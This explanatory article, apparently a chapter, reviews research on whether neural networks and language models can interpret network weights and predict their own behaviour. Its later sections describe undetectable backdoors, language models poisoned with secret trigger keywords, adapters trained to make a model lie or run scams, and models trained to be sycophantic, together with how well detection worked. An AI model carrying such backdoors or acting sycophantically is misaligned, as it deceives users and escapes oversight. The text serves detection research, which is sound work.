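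Analysing the weights is better than trying every input. Once we know which ReLU units are active (those whose totals are above zero), the network reduces to linear equations. The XOR network from the previous section has *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) and *y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂. Suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1, including fractions.

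1. The total *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative, so *h*₁ always equals *x*₁ + *x*₂.
2. If *h*₂ is inactive, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 1. The output equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, so it is also at most 1.
3. If *h*₂ is active, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ is more than 1. The output is 2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂, so it is less than 1.

Two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no number of test runs could do. But *n* units can be active or inactive in 2ⁿ combinations, so a network with 300 units could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases to check.

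*Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. ReLU units can imitate logical operations such as "or", so a network can be built that outputs 1 only when its inputs solve a given logic puzzle. Finding out whether the network ever outputs 1 then means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. A single run is enough to confirm that a particular input violates a property, just as a proposed solution to the puzzle is easy to check.

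*Reluplex* also introduces an algorithm that often does much better than the worst case. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, the algorithm first ignores the ReLU units and solves only the linear equations. From these it works out limits on each unit's total, which often show that the unit is always active or always inactive, as with *h*₁ above. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only for the remaining units. Researchers used it to prove several properties of ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes the method as efficient in practice because many cases need no splitting.

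These successes are still a long way from language models. Three hundred units is about a tenth of the number in Kundu's Go network, which is also tiny. The method also requires someone to write the property as linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. That works for "the output never exceeds 1", but nobody knows how to write "I refuse dangerous requests" in that form.

### Finding the responsible neurons

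A network might also try to find out which of its neurons produce a behaviour. Researchers call such a set of neurons a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to find several kinds of circuit in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks that also form part of most language models. In their results, "polynomial time" means that the work grows only as some fixed power of the size of the problem:

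| What to find | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that produces the same output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A set of neurons of limited size whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A circuit of any size that works by itself, and one neuron that it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

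Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. They involve a search within a search, which here means looking for a circuit that works and testing each candidate by looking for an input on which it fails. Keeping the network shallow does not make the first two problems easy. There is also no efficient way to get reliably close to the smallest circuit under any of the five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

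If we delete *h*₂ from the XOR network, the remaining circuit outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is correct for three of the four inputs but gives 2 instead of 0 for 1 and 1. Someone who had tested only those three would conclude that *h*₁ alone computes XOR. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap in difficulty between the two columns partly explains such "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit passes the researchers' tests and then fails on new inputs.

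The task in the third row of the table is much easier because it requires less. One way to find such a circuit is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, and the neuron whose deletion changed the output is essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron, as long as deleting everything would change the output. The circuit may include many neurons that contribute nothing, but it would give a system a starting point for switching off an unwanted response to a particular input.

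Even a reader with good methods may be unable to find some behaviour in a network's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone using certain training methods can give a network hidden behaviour that no efficient inspector could detect, even with full access to the weights.

### Worst cases and good approximations

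An NP-completeness proof shows that some networks are probably very hard to analyse, but not that a particular trained network is one of them. The 300-unit aircraft networks were not. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far suggests they don't, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or unnecessarily large. This is compatible with the aircraft result, because verifying a small network is a different problem from finding the smallest circuit in a larger one.

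Many decisions also don't require certainty. If a loan-screening model runs a copy of itself on 3,000 applications, drawn at random from the kind it will receive, and finds no mistakes, the test supports about 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%. The test would not reveal a mistake it makes once in a million cases, or one that depends on applications unlike those in the sample, but it could be enough to decide how often to involve a human reviewer. The results on approximation do not rule this out, since they concern how close a circuit's size is to the smallest possible. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether circuits that only roughly reproduce a network's output would be easier to find.

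Most of these limits apply equally to anyone else who reads the network's weights. Verification and circuit finding are just as hard for an engineer with the same file, and hidden behaviour is hidden from both. The exception is the agent that does the opposite of its own prediction. An engineer could read its weights, predict its choice correctly and keep quiet, but the agent could not use that prediction without making it false.

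## What do language models learn from another network's raw weights?

In November 2026, several groups of researchers gave language models the weights of other, much smaller neural networks and asked what those networks did. None of these experiments shows a model reading its own weights, but they do show whether a general-purpose language model has learned any method of interpreting weights. If it has, the argument that access to weights changes very little is much weaker.

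Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported the first results in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, about them in plain English. Kundu, who repeated their study with Claude Opus 5.5, gives these figures for it:

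| Question to Astra | Networks | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does it play? | 4 game-players | 4 of 4 |
| Which shape does it draw? | 3 image generators | 3 of 3 |
| What kind of text did it learn from? | 3 small language models | 6 of 6 |
| Which of its parts copy earlier text? | The same 3 models | Exactly right for all 3 |
| Which of two models agrees with users even when they are wrong? | Pairs of small language models | 0 of 4 |

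Takehi and colleagues described their results as early and released their logs. According to Kundu, they tried most questions only one to four times and stated no grading rules or controls. The post also reports that Astra repaired faulty networks and wrote new ones.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeats Matthew Honnibal's objection that only three of the experiments used raw weights alone. In the tests on language models, Astra could also do arithmetic on the weights in Python, so those tests were a mild form of tool-assisted inspection. The follow-up studies are preprints from the same month, and most tested each network only a few times.

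### Pictures in the first layer

The MIT game-players see a board of 10 by 10 squares. Their input has a separate copy of the board for each kind of object, such as the player's piece, moving objects and rewards, and the question given to Astra specified which copy was which. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the question three times for each of the four games, and both models answered correctly all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, neither model did better than chance, so their correct answers must have depended on the weights and not just on the wording of the question.

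The first layer is informative because training changes the weights leaving an input only when that input is nonzero. In Breakout, the paddle moves along the bottom row, so only the bottom squares of the paddle's board are ever switched on. The weights leaving those squares grow, while the weights leaving the other squares keep their small random starting values. Measuring the size of the weights square by square therefore gives a rough picture of where each kind of object appeared. Sean Goedecke drew such pictures with a few lines of code, and a person can easily spot Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze in them.

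To find out whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games and asked about each one three times:

| Game | What Astra found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| A falling asteroid tries to hit a spaceship that shoots at it | A goal on the bottom row and moving hazards on the way down | That the spaceship fires the hazards |
| Whac-A-Mole, where standing still whacks the mole | Nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the name of the game | That standing still whacks the mole |
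| A shooter stuck on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots | That the player stays on one row | In two attempts, that "up" and "down" fire shots |

In the remaining attempt at the shooter, Astra noticed that the network had strong weights for "up" and "down" even though the player never left its row. It correctly concluded, with 64% confidence, that these actions must fire at targets above and below. Correct inferences like this were the exception. In all three attempts at the asteroid game, Astra described the layout almost perfectly but misidentified the game as Frogger.

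Astra did read the layout from the network it was given. An earlier, less trained Whac-A-Mole network used only six of the nine holes. Astra identified exactly those six, but mistook the game for a treasure hunt.

Where objects appear is a fact about the network's training data. Knowing what a button does and when the network presses it is more useful for predicting what the network will do next. Goworek and colleagues point out that anyone checking a network for safety would need to catch the kind of fact that Astra missed.

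### Heads that copy

Language models use information from earlier text through components called attention heads. For each token, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far and passes on information from the ones it attends to. A copying head, also known as an induction head, continues a pattern that has occurred before. For example, if a text has already mentioned the town of Kiruna and now reads "Kir", a copying head would continue it with "una".

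1. An earlier head has marked every character with the one before it, so the "u" in "Kiruna" carries the mark "r".
2. The copying head, which has reached the new "r", looks for a character with the mark "r" and finds that "u".
3. It raises the probability that the next character will be "u".

Kundu trained three small language models, one on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Latin letters. Each had 24 attention heads. Kundu then removed the layers that connect the network to characters, leaving about 7.1 million weights with neutral names. Claude could do calculations on these weights in Python but could not run any part of the network. To establish the right answers, Kundu ran the complete models on random characters repeated twice and measured how much each head attended to the character that had followed the current one the first time. In each model, one head clearly attended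 to that character.

Claude included that head in its answer in all 15 runs, and every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out. For the Japanese model, it named only the right head in all five runs. For the other two models, it usually also named heads that copied only weakly.

Claude found the heads by multiplying tables of weights from different layers. The products show, for example, whether a later head responds to the kind of output an earlier head produces. Claude compared the results with those for random tables. Composition, the problem that a weight's effect depends on the layers around it, is not always an obstacle, because a known calculation handles it for this kind of circuit. Researchers published the method in 2021, and Claude used their term for it, "K-composition", in every run, though the question gave no hint of it. Consistent with the argument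 about access, Claude already knew the method from training and did not get it from access to the weights.

Claude's knowledge of such circuits also misled it. In the Python model, the head that most strongly marked each character with the one before it was in the third layer. Claude never found it because it assumed such heads must be in the first layer.

### Knowledge that Claude brought with it

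For the Atari games, Kundu used networks that took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of a board, so the first layer held no picture. Kundu wrote the grading rules before sending the first question. Claude had five attempts at each game, with no list of candidates. Kundu counted a game as read if Claude named it in at least three of those five attempts and in no more than five of the 15 attempts at the other games. Claude was right all five times for Pong and Freeway, four times for Breakout and never for Ms. Pac-Man, for a total of 14 out of 20.

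For Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, Claude noticed that the network had a built-in preference for every action that included "up". For Pong and Breakout, it picked out the bytes with unusually large weights and then remembered what those bytes hold, which it could do because lists of Atari memory addresses are public. Kundu found both steps accurate, and describes the first as weight reading and the second as recall. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude identified the important bytes but did not name them.

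Recall was less helpful when Kundu asked what kind of text the three language models had been trained on. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, with 30 to 40% confidence, so its five correct answers for the English model are no evidence that it read anything from the weights. Claude had measured that the Python model seemed to distinguish 75 to 100 characters and the others only 26 to 38. This was a useful clue, because code uses many more symbols than ordinary prose, but Claude found a reason to dismiss it.

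Something similar happened with three networks that generate pictures of a circle, a square and a triangle respectively. Claude usually recognised the square and the triangle, but in all seven runs on the circle network it described handwritten digits, which are very common training material for small image networks. In one of those runs it said the strongest units seemed to trace a ring, but it still answered that the network drew digits.

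A language model that examined its own weights could make the same kind of mistake without anyone noticing. For example, Claude could say "I learned mostly from English text" without reading any of its weights, and the statement may well be true.

### Guesses from shape

The number of inputs and outputs can also reveal a network's task. Kundu used four standard control tasks, including CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). The tasks normally need different numbers of inputs, so Kundu gave every network 8 inputs and 4 outputs and filled the unused inputs with zeros.

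LunarLander also uses 8 inputs and 4 outputs. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, and its wrong answers had an average confidence of about 82%. It identified the LunarLander network correctly every time, but only because it gave that answer to nearly everything. Kundu admits that the design was a mistake and tried again with 10 inputs and 5 outputs, but that was the shape of a different benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts.

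In the second version, Claude did sometimes get information from the weights. It answered correctly in all seven attempts where it mentioned that some inputs might be unused, and incorrectly in the other 21. In one correct attempt, it reasoned that the weights leaving an unused input would never change during training, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and concluded that the task was Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-part arm. The same clue produces pictures of game boards, and Claude usually relied on that familiar shape instead. Its correct answers took much longer reasoning.

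### What the controls could rule out

Kundu included 10 untrained networks in these tests, and Claude recognised all 10 as untrained, often because their weights were still in the range that standard software sets before training. This shows that Claude doesn't just name a familiar task whatever numbers it receives.

In the other control, Kundu reordered the hidden units. Reordering changes the list of weights but not what the network does, as with the XOR network, so a reader who understands the network should give the same answer. Claude named the right Atari game in six of eight attempts on reordered networks, about the same rate as before. Kundu nevertheless calls the control close to trivial for Claude.

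The likely reason is that reordering doesn't change the numbers Claude relied on. Suppose the weights leaving one byte of memory are 3, −4 and 0. Their size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 5. Reordering the hidden units might change their order to 0, 3 and −4, but their size would still be 5 and they would still belong to the same byte. The biases of the output units, which identified Freeway, also stay in place. A reader could therefore pass this test without following any hidden unit from one layer to the next. The control would detect only a reader that depends on the order of the units, as Atkinson's did before it trained on shuffled copies.

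Goworek and colleagues shuffled all the numbers within a layer, which has the opposite drawback. Shuffling destroys the sizes of the rows along with everything else, so if the reader's performance drops to chance, that shows it used some pattern in the weights, but not which one.

### Right groups, wrong names

A more informative control changes one familiar feature of a network and keeps the rest. Ahmed (2026) did this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, using image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight as text, but no tools or class names.

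One classifier had learned from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Claude named the collection with 90% confidence and pointed to a genuine pattern, in which several hidden units push the four outputs for vehicles one way and the six for animals the other. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was as accurate as before. Claude found that these four outputs belonged together, but decided that the groups matched the usual order of the classes:

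| Output | What it really detected | Class at that position in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Claude interpreted nine pairs of classes in this network and got every pair wrong. The output weights show which outputs resemble each other but contain no class names. To work out that output 4 detects automobiles, a reader would have to trace the signals from the pixels through every layer. Claude relied instead on a class order it had memorised. In a later session on the original network, it acknowledged that telling a cat from a dog or a deer from a horse depended on the standard order. Ahmed ran the renumbered test only once, and the question invited Claude to name a well-known dataset, which may have encouraged it to rely on its memory.

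Ahmed also scrambled the weights within each layer, which reduced the network's accuracy to 7.78%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. It correctly reported that the division between vehicles and animals had disappeared, and said that its guess relied partly on CIFAR-10 being the most common dataset. But it did not detect the scrambling, and it claimed that the weights were evidence of colour photographs.

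Less familiar images led to similar errors. Claude named CIFAR-10 as the training data for all three networks that had learned from photographs of fast food. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals. One feature inside that network responded to green and favoured output 4, which meant trees. Claude identified the output correctly but thought the feature responded to dark green, although the feature's strength did not depend on brightness. It concluded that output 4 meant "frog".

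A network's shape alone can't explain all of Claude's answers. Ahmed trained two networks of the same shape, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on handwritten Japanese characters, and asked Claude about both in identical words. Claude described colour photographs for the first and grey pen strokes for the second, though it mistook the Japanese characters for digits. The difference between its answers must have come from the weights.

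Claude was better at calculations involving only a few numbers. Ahmed's networks keep running averages of how much their internal signals vary. With standard settings, the averages start at 1, and each training step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the newly measured value. If the measured values are close to zero, the average after three steps is about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Claude found values near 0.729 in networks that Ahmed had stopped after three steps, and correctly inferred that they had trained for about three steps. Claude needed to know the standard settings, but it worked out the number of steps from the weights.

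In several sessions Claude reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. Some of its mistakes fit that account. For a network that distinguished cats from dogs, it examined 10 of the 78 hidden units in one layer and concluded that the evidence was strongest at the top of the picture, where the animals' heads and ears would be, but across all 78 units it was strongest in the second of four rows. Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with memories of well-known datasets, but accepts that following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for anyone. Claude connected layers much better when it had a program to do the arithmetic, as in the search for copying heads.

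### Finding the sycophant

Kundu's most direct comparison between weights and a tool concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Takehi and colleagues had given Astra pairs of models made from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model, with one of each pair sycophantic. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all four attempts. It succeeded for all three pairs when it could also write test sentences and see how each model's heads divided their attention.

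Kundu built three new pairs of models. Every training question included a hesitant suggestion from the user about the answer. One model in each pair learned to give the correct answer and the other to repeat the suggestion, with otherwise identical training. On 462 test questions, the sycophantic models agreed with the user every time, while the honest ones agreed with wrong suggestions 16 to 23% of the time.

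Claude made two attempts at each pair from the weights alone and two with the attention tool. It could use Python in both cases, and Kundu randomly chose which model came first. Claude also had to name the head responsible for the difference, so Kundu could check it on 200 new questions. A head passed if its attention to the user's suggestion was at least 0.10 higher in the sycophantic model than in the honest one, and at least twice as high.

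| | Weights alone | With attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Astra identified the sycophant | 0 of 4 attempts | 3 of 3 pairs |
| Claude identified the sycophant | 6 of 6 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Claude's chosen head passed the check | 0 of 6 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

Working from the weights, Claude first found that the size of the differences between two models could not show which was which. It then calculated how strongly each attention head would copy answer labels, such as "B" or "3", from the text to the output. In one model of each pair, heads in the later layers copied labels much more strongly. Claude took this as a sign that the model repeated the user's answer, because repeating a letter requires copying it. It was only 70 to 75% confident, because it recognised that an honest model also has to produce a letter.

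The heads Claude chose this way were in the last two of the 18 layers. They gave about 0.08 of their attention to the suggestion in the sycophantic models and 0.01 to 0.03 in the honest ones. That is more than twice as much, but the heads failed the check because the difference was less than 0.10. With the tool, Claude chose heads in earlier layers, which ranked first or second of all 72 heads by this measure.

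These failures do not prove that Claude chose the wrong heads. Attention measures how much weight a head gives each token, but Claude had claimed that the heads copy labels to the output. A head could give a suggestion little attention and still pass it on strongly. Testing Claude's claim would have required switching the heads off and seeing whether the model became less sycophantic, which Kundu did not do. The check also favoured the tool, because Kundu graded the heads by their attention, which Claude had also used to choose them.

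Claude's score from the weights is also weaker evidence than it looks. Claude named the same head in both attempts at each pair, so the attempts were hardly independent. Counting each pair once gives three out of three, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. Claude also had the models' embedding, a table that translates tokens into numbers and, in Gemma, numbers back into tokens. Claude needed this table to calculate which heads copy a "B". The MIT post does not make clear whether Astra had the same table, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

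The task made the difference unusually easy to see. The honest models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so Claude was distinguishing models that copy the user from models that don't, rather than sycophantic models from models that give good advice. Claude also had two models to compare, whereas a network reading only its own weights would have no honest version for comparison and would have to decide how much copying is too much.

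### Suspicious files

Even the weights-only sycophancy test allowed Python, so it does not show what a model can learn about a language model just by reading its weights. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) conclude from 42 tasks that the leading models can read small networks without running them. They could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible change to a network from a difficult one.

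Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read weights without any code. They trained small language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned some of them so that a secret keyword would make them produce gibberish. Astra could open the files of a clean model and a poisoned one as text, and had to identify the poisoned one. When the model was poisoned from the start of training, Astra was right in all 10 runs. When the researchers added the poison to a finished model with a little extra training, Astra was right in seven out of 10, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

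In the 10 successful runs, Astra found that some very rare tokens had trained weights in the poisoned model but apparently untouched weights in the clean one. The difference was again between inputs used in training and inputs that were not. Astra identified these tokens as the secret keyword, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra picked the right file but misidentified what was wrong with it and never found the keyword.

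The researchers also trained four adapters that gave a model different personalities. Two were harmless, and the other two made the model lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter out of a pair in 23 of 32 cases. That would be unlikely by chance if the cases were independent, but all 32 used the same four adapters. Astra never worked out what the malicious adapters did. When the malicious adapter made the model misbehave only after a keyword, Astra did no better than chance at telling it from a harmless one. In 64 runs, Astra never identified the keyword or the behavior it triggered.

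## How well do models predict their own behaviour without reading their weights?

A network can use the information in its weights without reading them as input. When someone asks a language model whether it would approve a certain loan, the forward pass applies the weights as usual, so their number, symmetries and superposition are not obstacles.

A model may answer a question about itself correctly without relying much on knowledge of how it would behave. It could say "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" because that appeared in its training text or its instructions, and if it says it would approve a loan, it may be guessing that most lenders would. To rule out these explanations, researchers compare the model's answers about itself with the answers an outsider gives about the model after seeing many examples of its behaviour.

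### Predicting a single letter

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports the comparison that much of the later work responds to. In one task, the researchers gave a model a phrase such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete the phrase. If the model would respond with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Asking for the whole response would not test self-prediction, because the model could ignore the question and simply complete the phrase. Other questions asked whether the next number the model gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning.

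The experiment used two models, A and B:

1. Model A answers ordinary prompts, and the researchers record a property of each answer, such as its second character.
2. A trains on 30,000 questions about those properties.
3. This training changes A's behaviour slightly, so the researchers record it again and train model B on the same number of questions about A.
4. Both models predict A's behaviour on six datasets that neither of them saw in training.

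If the record of A's behaviour were all that mattered, B should do as well as A. It did much worse, whichever model played which part:

| Whose behaviour | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, from OpenAI | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, so general ability cannot explain why Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did. More examples would not have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than another model did.

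The trained models' predictions also partly reflected how likely their answers were. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked to predict the second character of its answer, it should give "a" with 70% probability. For Llama, the average deviation from these ideal probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so the model could not have learned these probabilities directly from them.

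Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by self-simulation. Its earlier layers would work out "Fuji", and its later layers would pick out the second letter, "u". This is possible only if the model has worked out "Fuji" before the last layer.

Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. Writing a review takes a separate forward pass for every token, so a model can't finish one internally before it has to answer.

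The advantage also did not extend to sycophancy, a habit that users might care about. Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

Even in the experiments that succeeded, the models' predictions were wrong more than half the time. The predictions also have no practical use, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who wants to know how a model would respond to a prompt can give it that prompt.

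### Comparing a model with its twin

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data, so Llama might predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does merely because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and propose a stricter test, in which the other model is as similar as possible to the one being predicted.

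They used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A language model's preference between two sentences, S₁ and S₂, follows directly from the probabilities it gives them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

A positive result means that the model assigns the first sentence a higher probability. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If the model can access its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a twin that differs only in its random starting weights.

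"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" found no advantage in self-prediction across 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. A model's answers about grammar matched a close relative's probabilities about as well as its own, and the difference was statistically significant only for unrelated models. The models did well on grammar both when asked directly and when judged by their probabilities, so they understood the questions. But the two methods often disagreed about the same sentences, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, led to the same conclusion.

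This result conflicts with the earlier one less directly than the two titles suggest. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict their own behaviour, and before such training the models in *Looking Inward* were also about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The objection about similarity still applies, though, because Binder and colleagues never trained a twin as the outsider.

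Another of their experiments partly answers this. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. This second round of training included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions fit the current model better than its earlier version, even though the two are about as similar as different models could be, so they can't be only a memory of what the first round of training taught it.

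### How much may the outsider know?

The dispute over privileged access is partly about which outside observer a model must outperform. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" conception of introspection, which requires only that a self-report give some insight into the model's inner workings, based on what is happening inside it at the time. Introspection in this sense need not be immediate or private.

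In one case, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly classified its own temperature as high or low. Temperature is the setting that determines how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The software applies it after the forward pass, so the model has no direct access to it. The model could still get internal evidence of the temperature by detecting tokens in its sentence to which it had assigned low probability.

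Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found no sign that models' reports of their own temperature setting drew on anything beyond the visible text. As Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) recount in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, models asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and models asked to write a "factual" one reported a low one, whatever the real setting. Overall, the reports were no more accurate than guessing, and a different model that read the same prompt and sentence did just as well.

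Song, Lederman and colleagues conclude that introspection must include privileged access, and they set a high standard for it. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), a model must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Aoki and colleagues define the outsider more narrowly, as someone who knows only the model's input and output text.

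The same result can meet one of these definitions and fail another. An outsider with a copy of Llama could find the second letter of its next answer exactly, using about as much computation as it takes to have Llama predict it, but an outsider with only transcripts could not. *Privileged Self-Access Matters* accepts the findings of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access in larger models after training, which suggests that the outsider in its definition does not have a copy of the model.

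The right comparison for judging usable self-knowledge depends on who needs the knowledge. A loan-screening model that could warn a clerk about its tendencies might be useful even if its developers could find the same tendencies by running tests, because the clerk can't run them.

### Habits learned in training

A network may also be able to describe its lasting tendencies accurately. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices and then asked them to describe themselves. The models could report which tendency they had acquired, even though the examples never mentioned risk as a trait. Song and colleagues mention another model that was trained to write insecure code and could report that its code was insecure.

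These models were not shown examples of their choices when they answered. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Self-Interpretability* that the reports reflect either access to the tendency itself or a side effect of training. Such a side effect could occur if training on risky choices made a model both choose riskily and call itself risk-seeking, without the model examining how it chooses.

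A follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), found that very small changes are enough to produce such reports. One was a rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of weights by multiplying one list of numbers by another:

$$\Delta W_{ij} = b_i\, a_j$$

For a weight table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the adapter stores 8,000 numbers and uses them to change 16 million weights. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations also reproduced the full effect. This makes the side-effect explanation more plausible, because one shift toward "risk" could change both the model's choices and how it describes itself. The internal representations differed between topics, so there was no sign of a general mechanism by which the model knows its own habits.

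Researchers have also trained adapters to make a model describe what later training did to it. But when *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested them, the rate at which they reported the hidden behaviour ranged from zero to 100%.

### Reporting how much each factor counts

"I am risk-seeking" is a vague statement, and a model has an even chance of guessing which of two tendencies it has. Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, buys condos. He gives each of five attributes a decision weight, a random number from −100 to 100 that says how much he likes or dislikes it. (These decision weights describe preferences and are not weights of the network.)

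Suppose that Macbeth gives a condo's size a decision weight of 80 and its ceiling height a weight of −40, and ignores its other attributes. One condo has a size of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.5 on a common scale, so it scores 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.5 = 52. Another has a size of 0.6 and a ceiling height of 0.1, so it scores 48 − 4 = 44, and Macbeth picks the first. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, were trained on 50 such choices for each character and were never shown the decision weights.

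The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated from these the decision weights that they actually used. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights. The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the model used and weights the researchers intended | 0.84 | 0.87 |
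| Weights the model reported and weights it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Guesses by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row shows that common sense about condos does not help, since Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its decision weights before training and 55% after.

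The training in reporting covered half the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. The training also improved reports about preferences that the experiment had not created. Singh and colleagues found that the correlation for these preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This is better evidence of general self-knowledge than the reports about Macbeth's condos, because nobody had recently trained the models to have these preferences.

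Whether the models had privileged access again depends on which outsider they are compared with. A model has an advantage only over someone who sees a single conversation. Singh and colleagues observe that anyone who can sample enough of a model's choices can calculate its decision weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. An outsider who repeated that calculation would get more accurate weights than the model reports.

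### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues call the decision-weight study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but argue that privileged access alone is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. They say the report must also come from a part of the computation that represents the model's own state as a state, in the way that some computer programs can obtain descriptions of their own variables.

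Suppose a simple rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever a model's activations become unusually large. The rule could be right nearly every time even if nothing in the model represents that an alteration took place, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish it from genuine monitoring.

On this view, self-simulation meets the first condition but not the second. A model that works out "Fuji" and then picks the second letter is thinking about a word, and it doesn't need to represent its own thinking to do so. Plunkett and colleagues accept a similar point about their study. Training may have stored the fact "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" alongside the habit of choosing low ones, in which case the model would be recalling a fact about itself.

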